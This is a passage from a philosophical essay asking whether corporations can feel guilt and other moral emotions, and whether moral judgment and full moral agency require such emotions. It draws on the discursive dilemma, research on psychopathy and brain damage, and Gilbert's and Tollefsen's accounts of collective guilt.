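# Whether corporations can have the moral emotions that moral judgment may require

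## Corporate agents, moral emotions and the argument that firms lack them

Some philosophers attribute corporate moral agency to companies and similar organisations, meaning the capacity to act rightly or wrongly in their own name and to answer for it. People assume this capacity when they say that a bank lied or an oil company behaved recklessly, sometimes without having a particular banker or engineer in mind. Since the 1970s philosophers have disputed whether such talk is literally true, and one objection concerns emotion. Many philosophers think that a creature that could not feel guilt would not fully grasp what it is to do wrong. A company has no body and, so far as anyone knows, no feelings. If moral agency requires feeling, companies may not be moral agents.

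The objection matters only if companies are agents of some kind to begin with. Nobody complains that a filing cabinet lacks remorse.

### Why a company might count as an agent

Peter French, an American philosopher, made the modern case for corporate agency in 1979. He argued that every company has an internal decision structure, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* divides into two elements: an organisational chart of posts and levels, and a set of rules, usually embedded in company policy, for telling a corporate decision from the personal decision of somebody who holds a post. When a loan officer turns down an applicant under the bank's lending rules, it is true both that an employee signed a form and that the bank refused a loan for the bank's reasons. French at first called companies moral persons, with all the rights and duties of human ones,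 but later retreated to "moral actors".

Christian List and Philip Pettit gave the idea a more exact form in their book *Group Agency* (2011). According to Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, List defines an agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like things to be, and the capacity to act on its surroundings on the basis of both. A company with sales forecasts, a strategic plan and staff who carry the plan out seems to qualify. List and Pettit still need to show that the forecasts and plans are the company's own, and not shorthand for what most of its members think. Their main tool for this is a voting puzzle called the discursive dilemma.

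Suppose that customers of a firm that makes wood varnish report lung damage, and its three directors meet to decide whether the firm is to blame. They agree that it is to blame if and only if the varnish harmed people and the firm was negligent. Director A thinks that the varnish injured people and that the firm skimped on testing. Director B accepts the injuries but thinks the tests met every reasonable standard. Director C thinks the testing was badly inadequate but that the medical evidence shows no damage.

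| | Harm was done | We were negligent | So we are to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director reasons consistently, but a board that decides every question by majority vote ends up holding that harm was done, that the firm was negligent and that the firm is not to blame, which breaks its own rule. The puzzle comes from legal scholarship. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) uses a case from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager, in which three judges must order a retrial if the first trial relied on inadmissible evidence or on a forced confession. One judge finds only inadmissible evidence, another finds only a forced confession, and the third finds neither. Two of the three judges therefore favor a retrial, although a majority rejects each ground.

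The directors can vote on the conclusion alone, which respects the majority's view of it, or they can vote on the premises and let the conclusion follow, so that the firm's position is that it is to blame even though two of its three directors disagree. Pettit thinks that organisations are under heavy pressure to vote on the premises. As Shoemaker (2019) explains the reasoning in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, outsiders need to predict what an organisation will do and why, and they cannot do so if its verdicts don't follow from its stated reasons. A board also inherits commitments from earlier boards and must fit new judgments to them. An organisation that disciplines itself in this way acquires judgments that its members would not reach by voting on the conclusions alone.

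A company can even hold a position that none of its directors believes. Suppose blame has a third condition, that the firm could have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost, and each of the three directors doubts a different condition. Every condition then passes by two votes to one, so the firm concludes that it is to blame, though no director agrees. Shoemaker calls a wrongful decision of this kind, which no member endorsed and for which no member is blameworthy, a "pure case" of corporate agency. When a company concludes that it did wrong but every member privately disagrees, it has no member whose feelings of guilt could count as its own.

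It is unclear how common such cases are. A director who foresees the outcome can vote tactically on the premises, which makes the firm's position depend more on its members' wishes than the table suggests. But Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, also point to more ordinary mechanisms that support the case for corporate agency. Directors often vote according to the company's existing goals rather than their own preferences. Subordinates filter the options, so a board of keen environmentalists may approve a dirty plan because the cleaner ones never reached it. Staff also carry out policies that they dislike or have never thought about. The law professor Meir Dan-Cohen took the idea further in 1986, when he imagined a corporation that replaced everyone in it, including managers, with computers. He thought the replacement would make little difference to its operations.

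Some philosophers deny that corporations are moral agents. Manuel Velasquez holds that a company's actions always originate in its members, and that it has intentions only in an "as-if" sense because it has no conscious mind. John Ladd compared organisations to complex machines, which can operate under moral rules but cannot work out values of their own. Fourie, writing in 2026, still classes the moral agency of corporations as contested, while treating their legal agency as conventional. The argument from emotion is mainly of interest to people who disagree with Velasquez, because if he is right, there is no corporate agent that could lack emotions.

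### The moral emotions

Moral emotions are emotions tied to right and wrong, and they differ in what they are about and what they move people to do. An engineer at the varnish firm who signed off a test she never ran might feel guilt, shame or remorse. Guilt is about the deed, which she blames herself for, and it pushes her to own up, make amends and change how she works. Shame is about her, as the sort of engineer who would do such a thing, and it usually makes her want to hide. Remorse is about the people with the damaged lungs. Shoemaker, quoted in LeBar's *Corporations, Moral Agency, and Reactive Attitudes* (2019), describes it as "the painful acknowledgement of what I did to you from your perspective". It keeps her going back over what they went through.

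Indignation is a response to somebody else's wrongdoing, and the indignant person need not be a victim. The victim's corresponding emotion is resentment. LeBar borrows the example of a philosopher who becomes indignant when he reads about Robert Mugabe's rule in Zimbabwe, though Mugabe never did anything to him. Indignation moves people to rebuke, shun or punish the offender, and it tends to soften when the offender shows guilt and a willingness to change. Empathy is understanding what someone else is going through, and empathic concern adds a wish to help. Neither requires that anyone has done wrong, although a person who lacked them would find it hard to feel remorse.

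Regret is easy to confuse with guilt, but one can regret a bad outcome without thinking oneself at fault. For that reason Konzelmann Ziv (2007), in *Collective Guilt Feeling Revisited*, thinks regret is the most that one can fairly ask of group members who took no part in what their group did. She also distinguishes guilt as the fact of being responsible for a wrong from guilt as a feeling. Companies can plainly be guilty in the factual sense, at least in law. The oil company BP, for example, pleaded guilty to several counts of manslaughter after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010. The dispute is over whether companies can have the feeling, or something that might stand in for it.

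The feeling matters so much because of a theory of responsibility that the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson set out in his 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment". Strawson drew attention to reactive attitudes, the responses people have to the good or ill will that others show them, such as gratitude, resentment, indignation, forgiveness and, towards oneself, guilt. On this view, holding someone responsible largely consists in being disposed to such attitudes and expressing them. People do not adopt these attitudes just to steer behaviour. Stephen Darwall, a later philosopher in this tradition, notes that indignation fades when we learn that the culprit could not have known what he was doing, but hardly fades when we learn that scolding him will only provoke him further. Björnsson and Hess call indignation non-strategic because it responds to the wrong and not to the advantages of getting angry.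 They require the same of guilt, so an apology made purely to protect a reputation looks like guilt but lacks its motive.

Reactive attitudes also come in matching pairs. When we are indignant, we demand that the wrongdoer take the wrong seriously, and a wrongdoer who feels guilt does so. Tollefsen (2003), in *Participant Reactive Attitudes and Collective Responsibility*, extended Strawson's framework to groups. She proposed that because people do resent and forgive organisations, that practice justifies holding organisations responsible without first settling the metaphysics of group minds. The pairing makes this extension harder to defend, because organisations may be unable to feel guilt. Szanto (2016), in *Do Group Persons have Emotions—or Should They?*, observes that blame is an inadequate response to a stone, and also to a person who cannot feel anything in return. If he is right, anger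 at a company may be misplaced, even though it is very common.

### The argument in three premises

A company without emotions might lack three things, which writers on the subject do not always distinguish. The first is moral judgment of its own, meaning a verdict about right or wrong that the company itself reaches and that can guide what it does. The second is full moral agency, which combines the ability to act on moral reasons with the standing to be properly held responsible for failing to do so. The third is fitness for blame, which an agent has when it makes sense to aim resentment or indignation at it. An agent can have one of these without another. A small child, for example, may judge that hitting is wrong years before anyone treats her as fully responsible. Säde Hormio describes, and questions, a default assumption that a legitimate target of reactive attitudes such as resentment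 must be a moral agent. Amy Sepinwall holds that a corporation could be a moral agent and still not be fit for blame, because it cannot feel guilt.

The argument from emotion concerns judgment and agency. In numbered form it runs:

P1. Making moral judgments of one's own, or being a full moral agent, requires a capacity for moral emotions.

P2. The emotion must be the corporation's own, and not only its members'.

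P3. No corporation is ever in such a state.

Therefore no corporation makes moral judgments of its own or is a full moral agent.

The premises entail the conclusion, so a critic has to deny at least one of them. P1 contains two claims, and someone could accept that full agency requires emotion but deny that a mere verdict does. The usual reason for accepting P1 is that emotions make moral considerations stand out and give an agent a reason to act on them that does not depend on fear of punishment. Paul Russell likens a person without moral emotions to one who cannot feel fear in the face of danger, and philosophers often cite psychopaths as real examples of people who lack moral emotions.

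P2 follows from how defenders of corporate agency argue. They insist that a company's beliefs and goals must be its own, since otherwise only its members would be agents, and Björnsson and Hess accept that its guilt must then be its own too. Matthew Baddorf makes a parallel distinction about responsibility. A company might be responsible derivatively, simply because a responsible person made one of its decisions, but List, Pettit and others make a stronger claim.

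P3 looks like the safest of the three, but its meaning is the least settled. If "such a state" means something a subject feels, few people will dispute P3. If it means a state that functions as guilt does, then P3 is a claim about how companies operate, and one would have to study companies to check it.

Parts of the argument are older than the whole. Virginia Held wrote in 1986 that the most significant difference between corporations and people is that corporations have no emotional life, and she rejected the idea that they could feel shame, yet she went on treating them as responsible. Three later writers turned the missing emotions into an objection:

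- Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), held that only the members of a collective can respond with feeling, and found this troubling because holding someone accountable works partly through feeling.
- Mitchell Haney (2004) objected that an account of reactive attitudes in terms of their function leaves out what it is like to have them.
- Michael McKenna (2006) compared holding people responsible to a conversation in an emotional language, and was extremely sceptical that a corporation could take part in it.

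McKenna's version is the most developed. He doubts that corporations are persons, since a person can reflect on her own motives and care which of them she acts on. But his main argument applies even if they are persons. To respond properly to resentment, one must recognise it as a demand for good will, and on McKenna's view one learns to recognise it by being able to resent. He allows that corporations can do immoral things and that we can assign them the cost of repair, but he denies that anyone can intelligibly blame the corporation itself, as distinct from people in it.

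Most of the direct replies are objections to P3. Björnsson and Hess argue that if companies, such as their fictional chemical firm Acme, can have beliefs and desires, they can also be in states that do everything moral agency needs guilt to do, whether or not anyone feels anything. They concede that a reader who finds corporate guilt absurd may instead conclude that companies don't have beliefs. Margaret Gilbert also rejects P3. On her view, people can jointly commit themselves to feel guilt as a body, and together they then make up, as far as possible, a single subject of the feeling. Rich (2016), in an Oxford thesis on corporations and criminal law, argues that companies have group-level emotional states drawn from the emotions of various members. That also counts against P3, although it comes close to a denial of P2.

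Others grant that companies feel nothing and reject P2. Tollefsen moved in this direction in 2008 by suggesting that employees can feel emotions on the company's behalf, though she acknowledged that this is not quite the same as the company having them. Björn Petersson holds that groups as such cannot feel guilty in the morally relevant sense, but that a member's guilt can have a distinctively collective character and so be a fitting response to blame directed at the group. Konzelmann Ziv defends a similar view against Gilbert. All of these views face a difficulty about innocent members. Blomberg and Petersson (2024) point out that if blame works by making people feel guilty, and guilt is painful, then blaming a group may punish a member who broke no obligation of her own.

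The remaining replies dispute P1. Shoemaker agrees that companies cannot take part in exchanges of angry blame and remorse, but he thinks there are several kinds of responsibility and only some require emotion. On Pettit's own account, which has no emotional condition, an agent is responsible if it acts freely on reasons that it can give and others can examine. David Risser, in the Internet Encyclopedia article, says a responsible organisation must act intentionally, be able to follow rules and appreciate its effects on others, and respond to censure by correcting itself. None of these conditions requires feeling, unless appreciating an effect on someone already involves feeling something about it. P1 depends on whether it does, and human beings are the natural place to test this because they have both moral judgments and emotions.

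## Whether moral judgment requires emotion

Philosophers who accept P1 do not all mean the same thing by it. Some think that a moral judgment simply is an emotional state. Others think only that a person without emotions would overlook things, or would not care, or would be the wrong sort of creature to blame. Evidence against one of these claims may leave the rest standing, so it helps to separate them:

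- The identity claim: to judge an act wrong is to have an emotion about it, or to endorse having one.
- The perception claim: an agent needs emotions to notice moral considerations and give them proper weight.
- The motivation claim: an agent needs emotions to be moved by its own moral judgments.
- The accountability claim: an agent needs emotions for others to be justified in holding it to account.

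The identity claim supports the half of P1 about moral judgment, and the accountability claim supports only the half about full moral agency.

### Judgment as feeling and judgment as reasoning

David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, gave the identity claim its classic form. He argued that if you examine a murder from every side, you will find motives, actions and a death, but you won't find the wrongness until you look into yourself and notice that you disapprove. Philosophers call theories of this kind sentimentalist. Jesse Prinz, a recent defender of sentimentalism, holds that to judge stealing wrong is to have a lasting disposition to feel guilt or shame when one steals and anger or something like it when others do. On this view, a magistrate can judge a theft wrong while feeling nothing, because people can have a disposition to feel an emotion without feeling it at that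 moment.

In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Allan Gibbard defends a looser version of the view that moral judgment requires emotion. He argues that to judge an act wrong is to accept norms under which it is fitting for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to be angry with her. So a woman too numbed by depression to feel guilt can still judge that she has wronged a friend, because she thinks guilt would be fitting.

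Gibbard explains judgments of wrongness partly in terms of guilt, so he needs a description of guilt that does not already mention wrongness. Most philosophers take guilt to contain the thought that one has done wrong, which would make his explanation circular. Zhao, in *Guilt without Perceived Wrongdoing*, disagrees with them. He discusses Darin Strauss, who at eighteen killed a classmate when her bicycle swerved across two lanes into the path of his car. The police found that he was not at fault, and he did not blame himself, yet he felt guilty for decades. Zhao thinks that guilt involves only the sense that part of oneself is implicated in something bad. This would remove the circularity, but if guilt can be fitting for a blameless driver, as Zhao's account allows, then fitting guilt does not show that anyone did wrong. Gibbard can still appeal to anger, the other half of his formula,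 since nobody should be angry with Strauss.

Strauss had the emotion without making the moral judgment. According to P1, an agent with no capacity for moral emotion could not make the judgment at all. Rationalists, whose view comes mainly from Immanuel Kant, think such an agent could. They hold that moral judgments are judgments about what there is reason to do, and that anyone who can reason can make them. An engineer might conclude that she must not fake a safety test because she could not accept a general practice of faking them, whether or not the thought of faking one upsets her.

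In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), Jeanette Kennett uses the case of autism to argue that moral agency does not require empathy. A common explanation of why psychopaths are amoral is that they lack empathy. Many writers have described autism as an impairment of empathy too, yet it is not at all clear that autistic people are amoral. Some take fairness and duty very seriously, and work out by explicit reasoning what other people pick up from a face or a tone of voice. Kennett concludes that their moral thinking fits Kant's account of moral agency better than Hume's.

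The word "empathy" covers two abilities, though. Cognitive empathy is working out what someone else is feeling, and affective empathy is being moved by it. Autistic people's difficulties appear to lie mostly with cognitive empathy. A man who fails to notice that his sister is upset may be very distressed when she tells him, and a sentimentalist will not think he lacks anything that matters. Victoria McGeer also objects that the autistic concern with rules may itself grow out of a strong feeling for order. Kennett's case is therefore good evidence against theories that make the quick reading of other people's feelings essential to morality. It has much less force against Prinz, whose theory depends on guilt and anger, which autistic people can feel.

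### What psychopaths know about right and wrong

Psychopaths look like a better test, because clinicians describe them as lacking guilt and remorse as well as empathy. Researchers usually identify them with the Hare Psychopathy Checklist, which scores twenty items for a maximum of 40 points, with a conventional cut-off of 25 or 30. Hervey Cleckley, the American psychiatrist who shaped the modern concept, compared the condition to colour blindness. His patients could use moral words fluently, but he thought they did not perceive what the words referred to. Prinz agrees, writing that psychopaths "seem to comprehend morality, but they really don't". If Prinz is right, people who lack moral emotions also lack moral judgments, as the identity claim predicts.

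The best-known experimental support is a 1995 study by the psychologist James Blair, which used a task designed for children. Levy (2014) explains in *Psychopaths and blame* that children as young as three will say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting someone is wrong whatever the teacher says. They thus distinguish conventional rules, which depend on authority, from moral rules, which do not. Blair expected psychopaths to treat moral rules as conventions, but they tended to say that no transgression was acceptable, whoever permitted it. He took this as a failure to draw the distinction, and attributed it to a missing response to other people's distress. In a 1997 follow-up, he and his colleagues measured the skin conductance of 18 psychopathic men, a sign of arousal, as they looked at pictures. The men reacted less than other prisoners to crying faces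 but normally to a coiled snake or a shark's open mouth.

Sackris points out in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment* that Blair's 1995 study tested just ten psychopaths, all of them white men confined in a treatment facility, and that only six of the ten failed to draw the distinction as the controls did. Sackris also suggests that they may have been strict because men locked up in a psychiatric hospital have good reason to sound as if they take every rule seriously.

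In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) redesigned the task so that prisoners gained nothing by condemning everything. They had 109 prisoners sort transgressions into moral and conventional ones. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he sorted them, but some components of the score did, as did IQ and other factors unrelated to psychopathy. According to Sackris, every attempt to replicate Blair's original result has failed.

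Results in the wider literature are similar. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some studies used dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to stop a train that would kill five others. Others used Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral reasoning, which ranks people's reasons from avoiding punishment up to universal principles. The correlation between psychopathy and atypical answers was 0.14, so psychopathy accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in answers. Correlations in single samples ran from −0.41 to 0.67. Published studies averaged 0.18 and unpublished ones 0.03, so even the small overall figure may be too high.

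Two features of the data limit what we can conclude from this average. Fewer than a tenth of the participants came from forensic samples. Most of the others were students or members of the public who filled in questionnaires, and few of them can have been clinical psychopaths, although Marshall and colleagues found no significant difference between types of sample. They also counted a willingness to sacrifice one person to save five as atypical, though many moral philosophers would give the same answer on principle.

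A newer method distinguishes a strong concern for saving the five from a weak objection to killing the one. Luke, Neumann and Gawronski, in *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment*, applied it to 443 people and found that those with stronger psychopathic traits were less sensitive to moral norms but not reliably more or less sensitive to consequences. The link with norms was clearest for the interpersonal and emotional traits. This is modest evidence for sentimentalism, from a larger and better-designed study than Blair's.

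Sentimentalists have another reply to the null results. A prisoner who sorts the transgressions correctly may know only what other people call wrong, much as an atheist can know which foods a religion forbids. To test this, psychologists gave dilemmas to American online workers and asked some whether they personally found an act acceptable, and others whether society would. If psychopathy affected only people's knowledge of social standards, its correlation with their answers should have been the same in both groups. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research with dilemmas, reports that knowledge of society's standards and personal standards both seem to play a part. The sorting task cannot be used to separate the two, so Aharoni and colleagues' result shows that psychopaths can recognise moral rules but leaves open whether they accept them.

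A more basic doubt is whether psychopaths lack the emotions at all. In a review published in 2025, Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues examined 66 studies of empathy in 5,711 people assessed with Hare's checklists. Of the 1,672 effects reported, 89 percent were not statistically significant, and the share was higher in studies with more statistical power. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* summarises these results. Larsen's book *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025) goes further, attacking the science behind the diagnosis and the courts' use of it.

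The review has its own weaknesses. The reviewers counted significant results without considering how large the effects were, and they found 182 significant effects out of 1,672, when chance alone would produce about 84. The validity of many of the empathy tests is also doubtful. But if the reviewers are even roughly right, psychopaths are poor evidence for either the sentimentalist claim that a lack of feeling destroys moral judgment or the rationalist claim that people can judge well without feeling.

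### Noticing, caring and being blamed

Paul Russell's and Ishtiyaque Haji's views centre on the claim that emotion helps people perceive moral reasons. Russell thinks that responsible agents need "moral sense", a capacity to feel and understand moral sentiments, to respond properly to moral reasons. Haji argues that emotional insensitivity dulls ethical perception. Someone unmoved by other people's fear or grief will miss some of what makes an act cruel, and may therefore be less responsible for it. On both views, a psychopath could still make moral judgments but would make mistakes in particular cases, above all where the wrong lies in what the victim experiences.

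A few small studies, covering only a few kinds of case, found the errors that Russell and Haji would expect. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) gave stories to 20 psychopathic and 25 other offenders, varying whether a character meant harm and whether harm resulted. The groups differed only over accidents, which the psychopathic offenders judged more permissible. Most people partly blame someone who unwittingly poisons a colleague's coffee, perhaps because they keep thinking about the victim. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (Cardinale and Marsh, 2015) found that psychopathic traits affected judgments about frightening people but had little effect on judgments about injuring them. Cardinale and Marsh suspect that standard dilemmas don't detect this problem because participants can answer them from abstract principles.

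Critics reply that emotion does not serve moral judgment alone. Sackris argues that if feelings help people judge anything, they help with everything, so a person with blunted feelings should have trouble choosing lunch as well as telling right from wrong. He therefore doubts that anyone could lose only moral judgment. Coates (2017), in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, uses similar ideas from the neurologist Antonio Damasio to defend rationalism. If feelings are part of how people respond to reasons of every kind, psychopaths may fail to respond to reasons because of a defect of feeling, and morality may still be a matter of reason. On this view, a rationalist can accept the perception claim, so it no longer divides the two camps.

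Two studies of psychopathy bear on the motivation claim. Maaike Cima and colleagues found in 2010 that psychopathic offenders answered moral dilemmas much as other people did, and concluded that they know right from wrong but don't care. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 2013) asked 102 French students whether sacrificing one person to save others was acceptable and whether they would do it themselves. Students with stronger psychopathic traits were more willing to make the sacrifice but no more likely to call it acceptable. Both questions were hypothetical, so the study didn't test how the students would actually behave.

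Philosophers disagree about whether psychopaths make moral judgments. Michael Smith, a rationalist, thinks that a genuine moral judgment moves anyone who is thinking rationally, and he denies that psychopaths really make moral judgments. Chris Zarpentine has cited psychopaths against Smith as possible examples of people who reason well but are indifferent to morality. Kennett (2006), in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?*, argues that rationalist accounts are compatible with the evidence. Much of this dispute is about the meaning of "judgment". If a verdict has to move the person who reaches it, the motivation claim becomes part of the identity claim, or something close to it. If it doesn't, an agent can judge correctly and still be a bad agent, and many people would describe themselves that way.

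No experiment can settle the accountability claim directly, because whether someone deserves blame is a moral question. Levy thinks that psychopaths do not deserve full blame even if they know what morality requires. He thinks harms work like insults, which carry less contempt when the speaker doesn't understand what humiliation is. *Conversation, Responsibility, and Autism Spectrum Disorder* uses autism to object to McKenna's conversational account of responsibility, since an agent can be bad at conversation and still be fully answerable for what she does.

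### Early and late brain damage

Evidence from brain injuries does not depend on the diagnosis of psychopathy. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and above the eyes, helps connect emotion with decisions, and people with damage to it often become emotionally flat and make disastrous choices. The effect on their moral judgment seems to depend on when the injury occurred.

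Damasio's group studied a man known as EVR, who lost much of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex during surgery for a brain tumour at 35. His marriage and finances collapsed, but he still reasoned at the highest level of Kohlberg's scale, which most people never reach. In 1999 the same group described two patients who had injured this region before they were sixteen months old. As adults they lied and stole without apparent remorse, despite growing up in stable homes, and they reasoned about moral problems much as young children do, in terms of avoiding punishment. A 2014 study found that patients injured in childhood or adolescence were unusually willing to endorse self-serving wrongs, and more so the earlier the damage.

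Injuries in adulthood do have some effect. In 2007 Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues compared six patients who had suffered such damage as adults with healthy people and people with injuries elsewhere in the brain. The six gave ordinary answers to most questions but were much readier to approve of actions like smothering a baby to save a group in hiding. But Sackris cites a patient whose limbic system, a set of structures central to emotion, was completely destroyed with no effect on his conception of morality. Some of what goes wrong in these patients may not concern moral judgment. Blair's *The roles of orbital frontal cortex in the modulation of antisocial behavior* (2004) links a neighbouring region to aggression in response to threat or frustration, as distinct from aggression in pursuit of a goal.

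This suggests that people need emotion more to learn morality than to keep using what they have learned. The evidence is thin, since much of the argument depends on the two patients from 1999 and none of these injuries removes emotion entirely. EVR also had 35 years of ordinary feeling before his operation, so his case cannot show that someone who had never felt anything could have learned to judge as he did.

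### What each claim would ask of a group

A company differs from all of these people because it consists largely of people who have feelings. Even if it has none of its own, it can use their judgment. How much that helps depends on which of the four claims is true.

It does not help at all on Prinz's version of the identity claim, because the varnish firm whose directors disagreed about the lung injuries would itself need a disposition to feel guilt over its own wrongs and anger over other people's. If only a director has the disposition, the judgment is the director's. Gibbard's version looks easier to meet, because a board can accept a norm. It can resolve that people injured by a badly tested varnish are entitled to be angry with the firm, and have the firm treat them accordingly. But Gibbard also requires the board to accept that guilt on the firm's part would be fitting, and it is hard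 to see what that amounts to if the firm cannot feel anything.

The perception claim requires much less of a corporation, because its members can do the noticing. Suppose a woman in customer service reads a letter from a man who can no longer climb his stairs, is shaken, and marks it urgent. If the firm's rules send urgent letters to the directors and require them to answer, her feeling has made the injury stand out for the firm as it would for a person. A defender of P2 may object that the alarm was hers and not the firm's, but the perception claim gives no reason to think this matters, so P2 would need a separate argument. The arrangement does depend on an employee who can be shaken, which Dan-Cohen's corporation of computers would not have.

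If emotion matters mainly for learning morality, a company can rely on what its staff learned as children, and a safety code written by people horrified by an accident can keep guiding successors who never think about the accident. Koenigs and Young's patients hint that such a company might go wrong in painful cases the code did not foresee. The comparison is loose, since companies revise their codes and hire new people.

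A company can satisfy part of the motivation claim without relying on anyone's feelings. Once the board has decided on a recall, the notices go out because sending them is somebody's job, whether or not that person cares about the recall. But an emotionless company may lack a reason to keep to its verdict when doing so becomes expensive. Björnsson and Hess describe Acme as committed to both profit and the environment, and they expect it to weaken or qualify its environmental commitment if the cleaner product turns out to be extremely expensive. People do this too, but some of them feel bad about it, and the feeling sometimes changes their minds. In a company, that resistance has to come from members willing to object or from rules that make the commitment hard to drop.

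Emotions that a corporation borrows from its members are least useful for the accountability claim. If a man who cannot climb his stairs writes to a firm in anger, the employee who opens his letter may feel terrible about his situation, but he is angry with the firm, not with her.

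## When members feel guilty on the company's behalf

The woman in customer service who read the injured man's letter may have felt terrible about what her firm had done. According to P2, her feeling is not enough, because the emotion must be the firm's own. But a firm signs contracts through its directors and knows things through its staff, and we don't treat the contracts or the knowledge as belonging only to those people. Some philosophers think members' guilt can be the company's in much the same way. Others think the guilt stays with the members, and that this is enough.

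Two imaginary versions of the varnish firm help to compare these views. In the paralysed firm, every employee from the directors down feels guilty about the lung injuries, but the firm keeps selling the varnish, leaves its tests unchanged and contests every claim. The apologetic firm publishes an apology and compensates everyone with damaged lungs, although no employee believes the firm did anything wrong. This could happen without cynicism if each director doubted a different condition for blame and the board voted on the conditions one by one. It could also happen because the lawyers had calculated that an apology was cheaper than a trial.

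Neither firm resembles an ordinary guilty person, who both blames herself and wants to put things right.

### Adding up the members' guilt

On the simplest account, a company feels guilty when all or most of its members do. But an engineer may feel guilty about a test she faked, which is personal guilt, or about what the firm did, which Margaret Gilbert calls membership guilt. In *Group Wrongs and Guilt Feelings* (1997), Gilbert argues that people who share in a group's intention can reasonably see the resulting act as "ours", and so can feel guilty about it even when they are morally innocent themselves. The philosopher Karl Jaspers could not stop feeling guilty about what other Germans had done in the Second World War, although he thought the feeling could not survive rational scrutiny.

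In some cases membership guilt is the only kind available. LeBar (2019) opens his article with an apology that executives of a Mitsubishi mining company made in July 2015 for its use of American prisoners of war as forced labour. The executives had not run the wartime mines, so they had nothing to feel personally guilty about.

Neither kind of guilt is guilt on the company's part. The directors' vote showed that counting members' beliefs does not settle what a company believes, and it would be odd if counting their feelings settled what it feels. If members' guilt were the company's guilt, a firm could also get rid of its guilt by sacking the people who felt it. The paralysed firm would feel as guilty as a firm can, yet its guilt would make no difference to anything it does. Social psychologists study "collective guilt" by asking individuals how they feel, but Ferguson and Branscombe, who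 reviewed that research in 2014, thought it unclear whether such measures capture collective guilt.

### Gilbert's joint commitment

Gilbert denies that members' guilt, personal or otherwise, is either necessary or sufficient for a group's guilt. Her alternative starts from joint action, such as two people taking a walk together. If one of them turns round and heads home without a word, the other is entitled to complain. Gilbert explains this by their joint commitment. Each had openly shown a readiness to commit them both, and after that neither could end the commitment alone. León and Zahavi explain in *How we feel* that the two need not have agreed on anything in words, since a glance may be enough. Gilbert calls people bound in this way a plural subject, by which she does not mean a group mind over and above them.

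Gilbert (2002), in *Collective Guilt and Collective Guilt Feelings*, applies the idea to emotion, arguing that a group feels guilt when its members are jointly committed to feel guilt as a body. In her example, Joe and Lisa promise to look after Phyllis's daughter Mary for a weekend, but do it so badly that Mary becomes depressed. Lisa tells Phyllis that she and Joe feel guilty about it. If Joe goes along with this, he is under pressure to speak and act accordingly, and Lisa may rebuke him if he shrugs the matter off.

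One objection is that a commitment is not a feeling. Wilkins (2002), in *Joint Commitments*, argues that Gilbert turns feelings of guilt into collective judgments, which need not involve any felt experience. Gilbert replies that she doubts even one person's guilt has to come with pangs. She adds that members may feel pangs because they have made the commitment, and that these might count as what collective guilt feels like.

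Petersson (2020), in *Collective Guilt Feelings*, has a better objection, because it does not depend on whether guilt needs pangs. People commit themselves to actions, not feelings, since nobody can simply decide to switch from hoping for something to fearing it. Joe and Lisa have therefore really committed themselves to expressing guilt, which they could do faultlessly without caring about Mary or Phyllis, because they want to look like decent people. A guilty person would also rather not feel guilty. Joe and Lisa may each wish to be free of their commitment, but nothing in Gilbert's account gives the pair itself any such wish. Gilbert accepts at least the first point. She has written that the parties' private thoughts and feelings are "not at issue" in what they have committed themselves to.

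León and Zahavi object that collective emotion doesn't require joint commitments. Babies of two or three months exchange smiles with their carers and become distressed when a carer's face goes blank, long before they can understand joint commitments. This is a problem for Gilbert's general theory, but less of one for applying it to companies, because their employees are adults who can understand such commitments. León and Zahavi also concede that the theory fits a group that has adopted a policy about its emotions, such as responding with contempt to anyone who betrays its secrets. A board that resolves to treat the injuries as the firm's fault does something similar, though most employees of a large firm never express a readiness to feel anything as a body.

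On Gilbert's account, the paralysed firm feels no guilt if its staff keep theirs to themselves. The apologetic firm can feel guilty although nobody in it does, provided its people have openly bound themselves to stand by the apology, even if they did so only to avoid a trial. Gilbert therefore gives the company a state of its own, as P2 requires, but that state lacks the non-strategic character that Björnsson and Hess think guilt must have.

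### Tollefsen's vicarious guilt

In *Participant reactive attitudes and collective responsibility*, Deborah Tollefsen describes collective emotions as those that people express as members of a group. They are subject to different norms from private emotions, since membership can make it appropriate to feel something that would otherwise be out of place. They also have different effects, because remorse that an employee feels as an employee may lead her to do things she would never do as a private person. Tollefsen admits that her approach "does not have the collective itself feeling the emotion", but suggests that it may still be enough to make a group an appropriate target of resentment.

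It is not obvious that employees' guilt on a company's behalf is the company's own guilt. A father may feel guilty about what his grown-up son has done while the son feels nothing, and someone angry with the son will not think the father's guilt is enough. Tollefsen could answer that a son can respond for himself, whereas a company can respond only through its employees. But in the paralysed firm, every employee feels the guilt she describes and the firm still does not respond. She might then require vicarious guilt to lead employees to act in their jobs, since its effects were part of what distinguished it from private guilt. That is a sensible condition, but it makes the firm's response depend on what employees can get done as well as on what they feel. On her view, the apologetic firm has no collective guilt, however much it pays, because nobody in it feels anything.

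### Emotions that belong to a role

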